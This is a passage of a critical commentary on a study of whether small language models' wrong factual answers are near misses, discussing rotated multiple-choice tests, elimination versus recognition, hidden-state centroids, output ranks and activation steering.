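For Llama-3.1-8B, near misses make up about a fifth of all questions. Exact match would score them the same as questions where the model's answers were not even close to correct.

The four orders rotate the options, so the right one appears once in each position. A model that always chooses the same letter is right in only one order and fails the test, whatever it knows. This guards against a preference for certain positions, but it may also make the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, look more ignorant than it is. That model answered almost half of the open questions correctly, so it knows many such facts. It may just be bad at multiple choice, like the copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B that never learned the format. Giving it multiple-choice versions of the open questions it answered correctly would help to settle this.

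### Recognition or elimination

Picking the right option doesn't require knowing the answer, because a model can also get there by ruling out the others. If it is left guessing among $m$ options and guesses afresh in each order, it has a chance of $q=1/m$ each time. The chance of passing the test is then

$$4q^3(1-q)+q^4.$$

With greedy decoding, though, a model may have only a weak reason to choose an option and still pick it in every order. Its chance of passing is then just $q$.

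| Wrong options the model can rule out | Passes with a fresh guess each time | Passes with the same guess every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| One | 11% | 33% |
| Two | 31% | 50% |

The smallest model's 6% is about what guessing afresh each time would give. The larger models' 52% to 60% is far above what guessing among all four options could produce, so they have some relevant knowledge. But the percentages alone don't show that they recognised the answers, because a model that could rule out two options on every question and then stuck to one guess would pass half the time.

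Much depends on the wrong options, and Rana doesn't describe how they were selected. One question asks what country Aníbal Ponce is a citizen of. The name alone would be enough to pick the correct answer, Argentina, if the other options were Japan, Norway and India, but not if they were Chile, Uruguay and Spain. The best evidence would come from including the model's own wrong answer as an option. A model that answers "Chile" without options, but consistently picks Argentina over Chile when given both, is using more than a hint from the name.

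Eliminating options does take some knowledge. A model that rules out Japan may know that Ponce was South American, just as a model that gets a birthplace wrong may know the country. A test whose wrong options are far from the right answer would detect this coarse knowledge, and one whose wrong options are close to it would detect more precise knowledge. Using both would show how much the model knows, whereas a single set of options only splits wrong answers into two groups, and where the split falls depends on the options chosen.

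### Signs of a near miss inside the model

Rana also tested whether a near miss can be recognised without showing the options. While a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a state. Questions that lead to the same answer end up with similar states. Rana took all the training questions on which a model had settled on the same answer, $a$, and averaged their states:

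$$c_a=\frac{h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n}{n}.$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the states for those $n$ questions at a given layer, and their average, $c_a$, is the answer's centroid. In Llama-3.1-8B, the centroid nearest to a new question's state matched the model's eventual answer 32% of the time at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other models had a similar jump at one layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers.

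Rana then took the questions that each model had answered wrongly and compared three scores:

- **Centroid rank:** the position of the right answer when all the answers of its kind, such as the 24 countries, are ordered by how close their centroids are to the state at the layer of the jump.
- **Output rank:** the position of the right answer when the same candidates are ordered by the probability the model gives to the first token of each name.
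- **Confidence:** the average log probability of the tokens in the model's own reply.

The table gives the chance that each score rates a random near miss above a random gap. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Centroid rank | Output rank | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

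The right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state in near misses, and between fourth and eighth nearest in gaps. This is evidence against pure luck, since lucky guesses among the options would be unrelated to the ranks. It doesn't rule out elimination, because a model that has only the information that someone was South American could also rank Argentina near the top of 24 countries. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B are less certain because it had at most a few dozen near misses.

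Another of Rana's experiments shows that the model's state controls its reply. For wrongly answered questions, Rana moved the state, late in the network, from the given answer's centroid towards the right one's. This produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with only 2% to 4% for random moves of the same size. The experiment doesn't show that the model had the right answer available, because Rana had to supply the direction of that answer, and moves towards a randomly chosen third answer worked almost as well.

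The internal states add little to the output probabilities for finding near misses, and the probabilities are easier to obtain. Computing either rank requires knowing the right answer, so the ranks can help a developer who has an answer key but can't warn a user. Confidence can be measured without a key, but for Qwen and Gemma it was no better or barely better than guessing.

Sampling might be a simpler test. If the right answer is a close second in the output probabilities, it should turn up in some responses when the model is asked the same question many times. Rana used only greedy answers, so the study doesn't show how often the narrowly missed answers would have appeared among the losing votes.
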